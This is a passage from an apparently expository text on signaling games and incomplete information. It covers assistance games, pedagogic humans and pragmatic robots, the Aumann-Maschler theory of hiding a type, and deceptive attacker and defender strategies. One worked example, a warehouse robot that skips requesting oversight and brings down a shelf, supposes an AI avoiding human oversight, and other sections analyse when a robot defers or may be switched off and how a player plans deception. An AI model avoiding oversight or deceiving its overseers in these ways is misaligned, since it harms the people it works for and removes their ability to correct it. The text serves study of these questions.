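μ(θ | h, a) ∝ μ(θ | h) if δ(θ) = a, and 0 otherwise

This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and 0. The coordinator wrote the strategy that determines these likelihoods, so the assumed and actual strategies cannot differ, and the belief is consistent. The game is now a problem for a single planner with a hidden state (s, θ), called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Some best plan therefore uses only the current world state and belief, not the rest of the history.

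The coordinator is imaginary, so each player must also be willing to follow the plan. Both are willing when they share payoffs. If the human could gain by switching alone, the new pair of strategies would have a higher shared payoff, so the original plan would not have been the best. The same is true of the machine, so a best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) uses properties of common-interest games to show that where sincere voting by people with the same aims leads to good decisions, some Nash equilibrium does too. Likewise, some equilibrium of the assistance game is at least as good as anything a literal human and a literal machine can achieve. A human who responds strategically to a literal machine can only help it in this game. In the running example, by contrast, copying novices left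 such a machine with a third less than it could have earned by always stepping in.

In a game with one move each, a best joint plan is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, whatever the machine would believe after an action the plan never uses. The machine would reply optimally to that belief. If some type gained by switching to the unused action, adding the switch and the reply to the plan would produce a better joint plan, which is impossible. A best joint plan therefore doesn't need a threat like the one that kept experts away from Manual in the Guided equilibrium.

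However, an equilibrium need not be a best joint plan. The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on a plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing the best joint plan is not the same as solving the game, because a real machine will meet people with whom it has no agreed plan.

### Planning only the machine's half

In each round, the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_M| rules, where |A_H| is the number of human actions, |A_M| the number of machine actions and |Θ| the number of types. In a cooking task with two ingredients, each player can add one, add the other or do nothing, so three possible recipes give 3³ × 3 = 81 rules and six give 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187.

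Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner can skip nearly all of them. The human knows θ and everything else that matters. Once the machine has a complete plan, including its reply to each human action, the human faces an ordinary decision with no hidden information. The method works backward from the end of the game:

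1. Fix a plan for the machine, consisting of an action r now and a follow-up plan v(a) for each action a the human might take.
2. For each state and type, find the value of each human action under that plan: Q_H(s, θ, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, r) · V(s′, θ; v(a)), where V is the value of the follow-up plan, already computed in the previous step backward.
3. Let each type take its best action, and record the value that results.
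4. Compare the machine's plans by averaging these values over its belief about θ.

The planner now chooses among 3 actions per round instead of 81 or 2,187. With three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe task in 0.31 seconds. The number of possible plans still grows quickly with the length of the game, and the new method needed about five seconds with three ingredients instead of two.

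This shortcut is valid because the human and the machine share payoffs. The procedure finds the machine plan that does best once the human has responded to it. In the running example, that plan would be a promise the machine would gain by breaking, such as deferring to 49% of Manual users. With shared payoffs, if the human makes no mistakes, the best plan to promise is also the best joint plan, so the machine never gains by breaking it.

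The third step can also allow for mistakes by letting the human follow any rule that depends on the values Q_H, instead of always taking the best action. The most common is the softmax rule, the exp(βQ) formula from the previous section, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Only differences in value matter. If one action is worth 2 more than the only alternative and β = 1, the human picks it e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, or 88% of the time. With β = 5, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. If the two actions are equally good, the human picks each half the time, however large β is.

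### How teaching emerges

The game does not reward the human for teaching. Malik and colleagues describe a human who wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), while the robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human who wants soup is equally likely to start with meat, bread or tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with meat or bread. If the robot thinks the two meals equally likely and the human adds bread, the likelihood of that choice is 1/3 under soup and 1/2 under sandwich, so the robot's belief in soup falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

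In the best joint plan, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting adds nothing to the meal, but the robot infers from it that the human doesn't want soup. Researchers call a human pedagogic if they choose actions partly to convey information, and a machine pragmatic if it interprets those actions accordingly. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, this pair always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

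*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines teaching with softmax mistakes. The human is more likely to choose actions with higher values, which include each action's effect on the robot's belief. The robot uses these choice probabilities as likelihoods when it updates that belief. Because the action values depend on how the robot will update, each step backward through the game requires a fixed point, where the human's choice rule and the robot's interpretation are consistent with each other. The table gives the chance of cooking the right one of four recipes.

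| Human's β | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in both the human's behavior and the robot's interpretation, so the table can't show which matters more. In one of the paper's examples, the human does the same thing under both solutions. The human wants soup, but the robot expects salad. On the second turn, the human waits. The pragmatic robot infers soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach. The literal robot sees the same pause but doesn't infer soup.

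### Four models of two blocks

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* constructs a pragmatic robot in four steps, starting from a literal human. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each has one more to place, and the human goes first. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the team's payoff, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

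| Human places | Robot places | Payoff if the goal is wide | Payoff if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's prior probability that the goal is wide.

The softmax human acts as if building alone. For the wide shape, only the side position is right, so the probability that the human places the block there approaches 1 as β grows. For the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so the human chooses each with probability 1/2 at any β.

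**The literal robot.** This robot takes the softmax human as its model. If the human makes no mistakes and places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

μ(wide | side) = b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this belief is 1/3. The robot adds its own block at the side only if the belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3, so here it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started with the top, the robot would have been certain that the human wanted the tall shape and would have completed it by placing its block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it with either first move.

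The paper calls 2b/(1 + b) an inference ceiling. More generally, if an action is one of k optimal actions for the true goal and one of m for the only alternative, the belief in the true goal can't rise above mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the same model, Lazarski stresses that the bound holds however rational the human is. A softmax human working alone has no reason to avoid the side when building the tall shape, so a block at the side is never conclusive.

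**The pedagogic human.** This human expects the literal robot to reply, and to make occasional mistakes of its own by the softmax rule. Let x be the chance that the robot places its block at the side after the human does, and y the chance that it chooses the top after the human does. With b = 0.2 and a robot β of 1, x is 0.34 and y is 0.12. The values of the human's two actions are then:

| Goal | Value of side | Value of top |
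|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2x = 0.68 | −2y = −0.24 |
| Tall | 2(1 − x) = 1.32 | 2(1 − y) = 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now prefers the top, because that choice makes the robot surer of the goal and so it makes fewer mistakes. A human who wants the wide shape prefers the side. If the literal robot made no mistakes, x and y would both be zero, each row would be a tie, and neither type would have a reason to signal.

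**The pragmatic robot.** This robot applies Bayes' rule with the pedagogic human's probabilities as likelihoods. Its belief in the wide shape after a block at the side depends on how reliably it expects the human to act on these differences:

| Human's β | Literal robot's belief | Pragmatic robot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| No mistakes | 0.33 | 1 |

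The pragmatic robot places its block at the side and completes the wide shape once its belief passes 1/2. If the human is reliable enough, this works for any prior between 0 and 1, so the paper calls the robot corrigible, meaning that the human can correct it.

The differences that guide the pedagogic human can be tiny. If the literal robot's β is 10 instead of 1, a human who wants the tall shape prefers the top by only 0.0025. The human's β then has to be in the thousands for the signal to be nearly conclusive. These small differences matter only until the convention is found. Once the pragmatic robot interprets the side as "wide" and the top as "tall", the right signal earns 2 and the wrong one earns 0, so even a fairly careless human would follow the convention.

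### A consistent pair that builds the wrong shape

At b = 0.2, the literal human and literal robot form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if neither makes mistakes. The robot's belief that the goal is wide, 1/3 after the side and 0 after the top, follows by Bayes' rule from what this human does, and its replies are optimal. The human can't gain by switching actions, because both earn 0 with the wide goal and 2 with the tall goal. Yet this pair earns only 1.6 on average, while the pragmatic pair earns 2.

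The literal robot fails here even though its belief is consistent. It correctly models how a literal human behaves, and that human has no reason to change. At b = 0.5, however, the literal robot would believe "wide" with probability 2/3 after the human places a block at the side, and would place its own block there. A human who wanted the tall shape would then avoid the side, which would make the robot's model wrong.

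Allowing for small mistakes can eliminate the bad equilibrium, but this depends on the kind of mistake. Under softmax, the robot makes mistakes more often after the human chooses the side, where a mistake loses 0.67 in expectation, than after the human chooses the top, where it loses 2. That difference gives the human with the tall goal a reason to choose the top. If the robot made mistakes equally often in both cases, this human would still be indifferent and the bad equilibrium would survive.

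### When one round of reasoning is enough

The paper's theorem covers what it calls action-separable games, which satisfy two conditions as both players' mistakes vanish:

- Every goal has at least one best action for the pedagogic human, and no action is best for two goals.
- Signaling is free. After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start.

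Under these conditions, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot form an optimal equilibrium, and no further levels of reasoning are necessary. The first condition ensures that one action reveals the goal, and the second ensures that the team then earns what a fully informed team would earn. No pair of strategies can do better, so neither player can gain by switching. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player, which is far less than the time needed to solve a POMDP.

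Both conditions fail in the paperclip game. The human has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, so no action can identify the exact value. And a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to send the better signal. The game still has an equilibrium in which the human teaches, but the robot learns only a range for θ. The paper leaves to future work the cases where one action is best for several goals, which would require plans of several steps. It also notes that one round of reasoning may not give an optimal pair. For a game outside the class, a designer has to use a method like that of Malik and colleagues or accept an approximation.

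### Several conventions can each be consistent

Suppose the human and the machine in the running example share the same payoffs. Both get 1 if the human picks the mode that suits them, and 2 more if the machine defers to an expert or steps in on a novice. The best plan is for experts to pick Manual and novices to pick Guided. But the machine could also interpret the modes the other way round. The table gives each player's payoff, which is the same for both types of human.

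| | Machine takes Manual to mean "expert" | Machine takes Manual to mean "novice" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pick Manual, novices Guided | 3 | 1 |
| Experts pick Guided, novices Manual | 0 | 2 |

Both entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are equilibria. In the reversed one, an expert who switched to Manual would get the right mode but the wrong reply, and earn 1 instead of 2. The machine's beliefs are correct in both equilibria. Rules about off-path beliefs can't exclude the reversed equilibrium, because people use both modes. If the mode had no direct effect on payoffs, the two equilibria would be equally good, so comparing payoffs couldn't select one either.

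Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the human's action has no direct effects. A human can press a blue or a red button, and a robot then picks up a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to request the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue to request the red one is just as stable if both players expect it. People often settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In the block game, the literal human is the focal point. Both players start their reasoning from how a person would build alone, so they arrive at the same code without discussing it.

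Machines that learn by playing with copies of themselves can adopt arbitrary codes that strangers don't know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies partners who meet for the first time and play once. In its simplest game, two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they match. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Two players who pick at random among the nine will match one time in nine. The paper's method picks the tenth lever because it is the only one that both players can identify without agreeing beforehand.

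Focal points also appear in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which put language models in a similar position. In one game with many equally good matches, DeepSeek V3.2 chose 6 from options that included a row numbered 2 to 10, reasoning that other models would also see the midpoint as the natural choice. This reasoning works only if the same feature stands out to the partner.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures how much meaning players add beyond the literal content of a signal. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards that the holder can't see. The visible cards and the literal content of the hints determine the exact probability that playing a card will fail. In 9,017 plays by people, the failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than this calculation predicts.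 The difference was 1.6 points for programs trained to take past actions only literally and 22 points for the programs that used conventions most.

The difference doesn't measure skill, since those last programs scored higher than the average human team. Convention may not explain all of it, because a partner who only gives hints about playable cards would also produce some of it. The human players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they solve the coordination problem by agreeing before play, much as the coordinator does.

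### When the human has no reason to misreport

People can also tell a machine what they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats assistance as a signaling game with one extra move. The human's type is a utility function and random errors in judgment, and the human's message consists of choices between options. The robot updates its belief, then carries out its own proposal, does nothing, or defers. If it defers, the human can accept the proposal or switch the robot off. The solution is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

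Suppose a robot proposes that a shop ask a customer to return a faulty product, when the employee would have paid a refund at once. The robot thinks its proposal is better by 2 with probability 0.6 and worse by 2 with probability 0.4. Carrying out the proposal is worth 0.4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to an employee who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the employee errs with probability e, deferring is worth 1.2 − 2e, so the robot should still defer as long as e is below 0.4. But if the robot were certain that its proposal was better, any chance of error would make deferring worse than carrying out the proposal.

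Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is always optimal when the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal when the human makes errors and the robot is certain. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. In the shop example, a communication cost above 0.8 would stop the robot from deferring even to an employee who never errs.

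They also find that an honest message is the human's best choice, because the robot uses it to maximize the human's payoff. The exception is when the human's choices are noisy and the human knows in advance which way the noise will push them. If an employee is about to favor the immediate refund by mistake, then judged by that mistaken preference, the best message is one that leads the robot to favor the refund too. Benavoli and colleagues expect the advantage of such a message to disappear when the players interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to later work.

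The honesty result depends on the honest message leading the robot to the right action, which might not happen in the paperclip game. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so the honest demonstration would be two staples, but the robot would then make 90 staples when 50 of each would be better. The human instead makes one of each, which a literal robot takes to mean exact indifference. Shared payoffs remove any reason to give the machine a worse belief, but a person may still have reason to send a literally false signal if it leads the machine to a better reply.

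### When the machine has a secret too

A robot may know things that its user doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the human a private type θ, which describes their preferences, and the robot a private type ω, which describes the quality of its proposed action. Both players keep a common belief μ(θ, ω) over pairs of types, based on what they have both seen. Each player conditions this belief on their own type, so the human's belief about the robot is μ(ω | θ) and the robot's belief about the human is μ(θ | ω). The coordinator uses the common belief to choose a rule for each player. Tong also assumes that the robot sees the outcome of an action but not the numerical payoff, which could reveal the human's preferences.

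In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors may show that the shelf is about to give way, which has a prior probability of 0.3. The action is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, for an average of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot can ask for oversight, at a penalty of 100. An operator who doesn't treat the request as evidence still expects to gain 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot foresees this, doesn't ask, and brings down the shelf. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, a request raises the operator's probability of danger to 1, and the operator stops the robot. The robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the operator would want to stop it when the shelf is unsafe, so this shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 to the team.

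The bad outcome can also be an equilibrium. If the robot never asks, Bayes' rule does not restrict what the operator would infer from a request, so the operator's belief may stay at 0.3. The intuitive criterion rules out that belief, because a robot that knows the shelf is sound could only lose by asking.

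## When the human gains by hiding their type

In a zero-sum game, unlike an assistance game, the machine loses whatever the human gains, so the human wants it to respond as if it had no information about their type. But the human can hide their type completely only by acting the same way whatever it is, which makes their private knowledge useless. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how a player in a long game can balance using private knowledge against hiding it.

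### Two games with opposite answers

Suppose an intruder wants one of two files, A or B. In each round, the intruder tries one file while the machine guards one. The intruder earns 1 for trying the file they want when the machine is guarding the other, and 0 otherwise. The machine sees which file the intruder tried, but not which one they want or what they earned.

| File tried | Wants A, machine guards B | Wants A, machine guards A | Wants B, machine guards B | Wants B, machine guards A |
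|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two halves of the table are the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) takes them from Aumann and Maschler's work.

Let p be the machine's probability that the intruder wants A. An intruder who reveals nothing tries A with some probability x, whichever file they want. They earn px on average if the machine guards B and (1 − p)(1 − x) if it guards A. The machine will choose whichever is smaller, so the intruder does best to make the two equal, with x = 1 − p. The result is

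u(p) = p(1 − p)

which is 1/4 when p = 1/2. An intruder who instead goes straight for the wanted file earns 1/2 on average in the first round, but the machine then knows which file to guard and the intruder earns nothing more. Over T rounds this averages 1/(2T), which is better than 1/4 for a single round, equal to it for two rounds and worse for three or more. (An intruder who knows which round is the last should still go for the wanted file then, because the machine can no longer use what it learns.)

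The next example reverses the signs of the payoffs. A smuggler carries one of two goods, A or B, and in each round passes through checkpoint A or B. Each checkpoint detects only the good with the same letter, and the machine can staff only one of them. The smuggler loses 1 if caught. A smuggler who ignores what they are carrying has an average payoff of u(p) = −p(1 − p), by the same calculation as before. A smuggler can instead always use the checkpoint that does not detect their good. This reveals what they are carrying, but they are never caught, so full revelation gives 0.

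### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

The theorem covers both games and the cases between them. It starts with u(p), the value of the game in which the human reveals nothing, for every belief p. The smallest concave upper bound of u is written cav u. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that cav u(p) is the average payoff per round that the human can guarantee in a long game, and also the lowest average to which the machine can hold them.

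In the file game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so cav u, the smallest concave function that is never below u, equals u, and the intruder should reveal nothing. In the checkpoint game, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is convex and equals 0 at both endpoints, so cav u is zero everywhere. The smuggler gets this value by revealing everything.

In a third example from Aumann and Maschler, which Renault also gives, the human should reveal their type only partly. The human chooses Top or Bottom, and the machine replies with Left, Middle or Right. If the machine chooses Left, type A gets 4 and type B gets 0. If it chooses Middle, type A gets 0 and type B gets 4. If it chooses Right, type A gets 2 after Top and −2 after Bottom, while type B gets −2 after Top and 2 after Bottom.

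| Belief in type A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, if the human reveals nothing further | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cav u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the prior is 1/2, the human gets nothing by hiding their type, because the machine plays Right, and nothing by revealing it, because the machine plays Middle against type A and Left against type B. But at a belief of 3/4, a human who always plays Top gets 3 if the machine plays Left and 1 for any other reply. Always playing Bottom at a belief of 1/4 also guarantees at least 1. The human would therefore like the machine's belief to be either 3/4 or 1/4, and can bring this about.

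### Splitting a prior

The human chooses Top or Bottom by a lottery whose odds depend on their type, then plays that move for the whole game. In this example, type A chooses Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and type B does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the machine's belief that the human is type A is 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom. Later moves don't change this belief, because they repeat the first. The human earns 1 per round, compared with 0 from either hiding their type or fully revealing it.

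The same method reaches any set of beliefs whose average is the prior, which the martingale property requires anyway. Suppose the human wants the machine to hold belief μ_s with probability λ_s, where s is the signal that leads to it. A human of type θ should then send signal s with probability

λ_s · μ_s(θ) / p(θ)

If the prior on type A is 0.4 instead of 1/2, the human can still split it into 3/4 and 1/4, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Type A then plays Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.5625, and type B with probability 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125. The copying novices in the running example split a prior of 0.4 into 1/2 and 0 in the same way, and the formula gives their copying rate of 2/3.

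The theorem's upper limit holds because the human can exploit their knowledge in a round only as far as their action reveals it. Renault proves that the expected size of the change in the machine's belief in a given round equals the average gap between how the human's actual type plays and how the human plays on average over types. Since the belief eventually settles, the human earns little more than u at the current belief in most rounds of a long game. Averaged over the beliefs the human might induce, u is at most cav u.

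For the file game with a prior of 1/2, this argument gives an upper bound of 1/4 + 1/√T on the intruder's average over T rounds. The bound is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000. It is loose for short games, where the intruder can never earn more than 1/2.

Castellon Koltun and colleagues extend part of the theorem to any payoff that depends only on what happens in the long run, such as whether the frequency of some event stays above a threshold. The human can still guarantee cav u and no more, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Revealing it gradually wouldn't help, because the machine could wait until the human had finished and then play well forever. But the machine may no longer have a single strategy that holds the human to cav u whatever the human does. It may need to know the human's strategy first.

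One revelation is also not enough if the type changes during play. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a human who switches at random between two types without the machine seeing it. While the human reveals nothing, the machine's belief drifts towards the long-run share of each type. The human lets it drift under the payoffs of the file game, but reveals their type in every round under those of the checkpoint game. In other games they alternate between the two. When the drift is about to carry the belief into a range where hiding gives a low payoff, the human acts at random moments to send the belief straight to the far end of that range. Until this happens, the absence of the signal is evidence that exactly offsets the drift.

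### Why a correct belief is not enough for the machine

In the file game with a prior of 1/2, the intruder's best long-run strategy is to try each file half the time, regardless of which one they want. A machine that applies Bayes' rule to this strategy keeps its belief at 1/2. It then loses 1/4 per round on average whichever file it guards, so every way of guarding is a best reply, including tossing a coin each round.

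But if the machine tosses a coin, an intruder who wants A can try A every time and earn 1/2. The machine won't react, because under the strategy it assumes, even a hundred attempts on A in a row would not change its belief. Its belief is consistent and its reply is optimal, but the intruder can double their payoff by deviating, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. Among the replies that are equally good given its belief, the machine has to choose one that leaves nothing to gain by deviating. It did this in the semi-pooling equilibrium by deferring to exactly half of the users who picked Manual.

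Renault describes a strategy for the machine that uses no belief at all. For each type, the machine keeps a running average of what a human of that type would have earned from the moves so far. It can do this because it sees both players' moves and knows both payoff tables. In the file game with a prior of 1/2, it tries to keep both averages at or below 1/4:

1. Let e_A be the amount by which type A's average exceeds 1/4, or zero if it doesn't, and define e_B in the same way.
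2. Guard file A with probability e_A / (e_A + e_B).
3. If neither average exceeds 1/4, guard either file.

If the averages are 0.31 for type A and 0.27 for type B, the machine guards A three-quarters of the time. An intruder who keeps trying A soon raises type A's average and finds A guarded. By a theorem of David Blackwell's, the expected excess shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, whatever the intruder does. For other priors, the limits come from the line that touches cav u at the prior. At a prior of 0.4, they are 0.36 for type A and 0.16 for type B. Their average, weighted by the prior, is 0.24, the value of the game.

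The machine calculates the weights in the second step from payoffs, without assuming anything about the human's strategy, so they only resemble a belief. This makes the rule safe, but not always profitable. If a naive intruder always goes for the wanted file, a machine that follows the averages may keep losing a quarter of the rounds, while one that knew of the habit would lose at most one round.

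### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to games in which the state changes as the players act. The name, N-CIRL for short, marks the game as the opposite of the assistance game. An attacker has a private intent θ, such as stealing payment details or disrupting a machine, that the defender doesn't know. In each round both act at once, the state of the network moves from s to s′, and the attacker receives a reward R that the defender loses. Both see the state and each other's actions, but neither sees the rewards during play.

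As in an assistance game, the current state and the belief μ are enough for planning, and the value of the game satisfies

v(s, μ) = max over σ_H, min over σ_M, of E[ R(s, a, r, s′; θ) + γ · v(s′, μ′) ]

Here σ_H is the attacker's strategy, σ_M is the defender's, and μ′ is the updated belief after action a. The attacker weighs the immediate reward of an action against what the defender will learn from it. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for v gives guesses that converge on the true value.

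The defender can't get a strategy from this formula, because finding μ′ requires knowing the attacker's real strategy, which the attacker has every reason to hide. If the defender instead assumes that the attacker plays the equilibrium strategy, it is in the same position as the coin-tossing machine above.

The solution is a second game, the dual game, which the mathematician Bernard De Meyer introduced in 1996. In the dual game, the attacker chooses the intent θ instead of having chance assign it, and that choice adds ζ(θ) to their payoff. If ζ(θ) is negative, it works like an entry fee. The defender looks for a strategy that minimizes the attacker's payoff from their best choice. In the file game with a prior of 1/2, the right fee is 1/4 for each type. A machine that can stop every type from earning more than its fee in the dual game can do the same in the original game, where the average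 fee under the prior equals the value of the game.

The defender carries the vector ζ from round to round instead of a belief. When it solves for its current move, it also chooses a new vector for each action the attacker might take, so after seeing the action it only has to look up the matching vector. The calculation doesn't use the attacker's likelihoods. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) points out the further advantage that the vector's size stays fixed however long the game lasts. A consistent belief still exists at every history the equilibrium reaches, but the defender can play its equilibrium strategy without computing that belief.

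### How well the defender does

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the approach with a thief and a guard, who each choose between a museum and a gallery in two successive rounds. The thief earns θ at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, or half as much on average if the guard is there too. Old records suggest that θ is 1/3, which would make the gallery more attractive to the thief, but θ has since changed to 2/3.

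A guard who trusts the records goes to the gallery in both rounds, and the thief visits the museum undisturbed. In the paper, N-CIRL's guard tosses a coin to choose where to go in the first round, sees the thief at the museum, and goes there in the second. This cuts the thief's total from 4/3 to 5/6.

However, the thief in this example makes no attempt to mislead anyone. Against a guard who will go wherever the thief went first, it pays to visit the gallery first:

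| Guard and thief | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard trusts old records, thief picks museum twice | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Guard learns, thief picks museum twice | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Guard learns, thief picks gallery, then museum | 1/4 | 2/3 | 11/12 |

The strategies in the middle row are therefore not an equilibrium of the two-round game. Learning still helps the guard a good deal, even against the bluff, but in equilibrium the guard couldn't assume that the first visit reflects the human's true type.

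The main experiment used attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take through a computer network. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes, drew the attacker's intent from a set of ten, and gave each unblocked attack step an 0.8 chance of success. The attacker earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender than against one that had inferred an intent from past attacks and treated it as fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can deceive for only so long before it has to pursue its real target. But the rival defender had generally inferred the wrong intent and never revised it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of allowing for deception from the benefit of learning at all during play.

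### Planning the opponent's belief

In recent work that computes deceptive strategies directly, the informed player often moves the opponent's belief to the point where the opponent is indifferent between actions.

In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, the attacker's type is the map it uses to cross a grid. One map is detailed near the start and coarse near the target, and the other is the reverse. The defender watches the first part of the route and then places one of two barriers, each of which is bad for a different map. At one junction, an attacker with the second map always goes up. An attacker with the first map would go right if it had nothing to hide, but sometimes goes up to mimic the other type. How often depends on the prior:

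| Prior probability of the first map | Chance that this type goes up | Defender's belief in the first map after "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.264 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The defender is indifferent between the two barriers at a belief of about 0.264. With even priors, the attacker's average payoff is −0.841, compared with −0.978 if the defender knew the map, a gain of 14%. When the prior is only 0.2, the belief would have to rise to reach 0.264, which would require the *second* type to go right some of the time. Its coarse map makes that route risky, so both types go up and the defender learns nothing.

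The paper's result depends on the assumption that the attacker commits to these odds and the defender knows them. In the paper, the defender then picks each barrier half the time. From the junction on, the first type earns an average of −0.354 by mimicking and −0.670 by going right, so an attacker free to reconsider would mimic every time. To remove that incentive, the defender would have to choose the barrier that hurts the first type about 85% of the time. The attacker's average over both types would still be −0.841, because the two barriers are equally good for the defender at this belief.

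*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* reverses the roles and gives the defender the private information. At each step the defender places resources on one of two assets, but only those on the real asset count, and the defender loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. In the test on a four-by-four grid, asset 0 is real with probability 0.2. The defender reinforces asset 0 first with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is a decoy, so seeing asset 0 reinforced first raises the attacker's belief that it is real from 0.2 to 0.53. After that first move, both types reinforce asset 0 until the attacker reaches a fork, where both directions have the same expected payoff at a belief of 0.53.

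The defender averages −16.68, against −20.6 if everyone knew which asset was real. A defender who always reinforced the real asset would also average −16.68 against this attacker. Deception helps the defender because the attacker has to play differently when it can't rely on the first move to identify the real asset. If the attacker knew that the defender always reinforced the real asset, it would head there immediately and hold the defender to −20.6.

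Both papers avoid the circular problem by changing variables. The program solves for the joint probability of each type, history and action, instead of separate beliefs and strategies, which Bayes' rule multiplies together. In the asset game, this makes every constraint linear, and a standard solver finds the defender's strategy in one pass. The attacker's strategy comes from the dual program, which contains no belief, much as in N-CIRL. In the map game, an attacker must behave the same way at all the places its map merges into one region. This condition reintroduces products of variables and makes the problem harder.

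In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026) directly optimize how the belief is split. In the continuous-movement games they study, the informed player never needs more distinct actions at a decision than there are types, even though infinitely many are available. An outer calculation chooses how each action should split the belief, and an inner one finds the best movement given that split. For a chase with ten time steps, the program can replan about ten times a second, fast enough to correct for random disturbances.

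The uninformed side can sometimes use a much simpler rule. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker travels through a network to one of two goals while a defender sends resources to one goal at a time. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal. The defender tracks the attacker's progress only towards the goal that was likelier at the start. At each step, it sends resources to that goal with probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards it divided by the length of the step, and otherwise sends them to the other goal. If a step of length 2 brings the attacker 1.5 closer to the likelier goal than it has ever been, the probability is 0.75.

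The attacker's progress over a whole journey adds up to the initial distance, whatever route it takes. An attacker bound for the likelier goal therefore faces the same expected resources there as if the defender had known its destination from the start, so only the less likely type can gain from secrecy. The likelier type loses nothing by taking a detour, and it mixes its routes in the proportions that make the defender's rule a best reply to the defender's beliefs.

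## Computing consistent beliefs and strategies in long games

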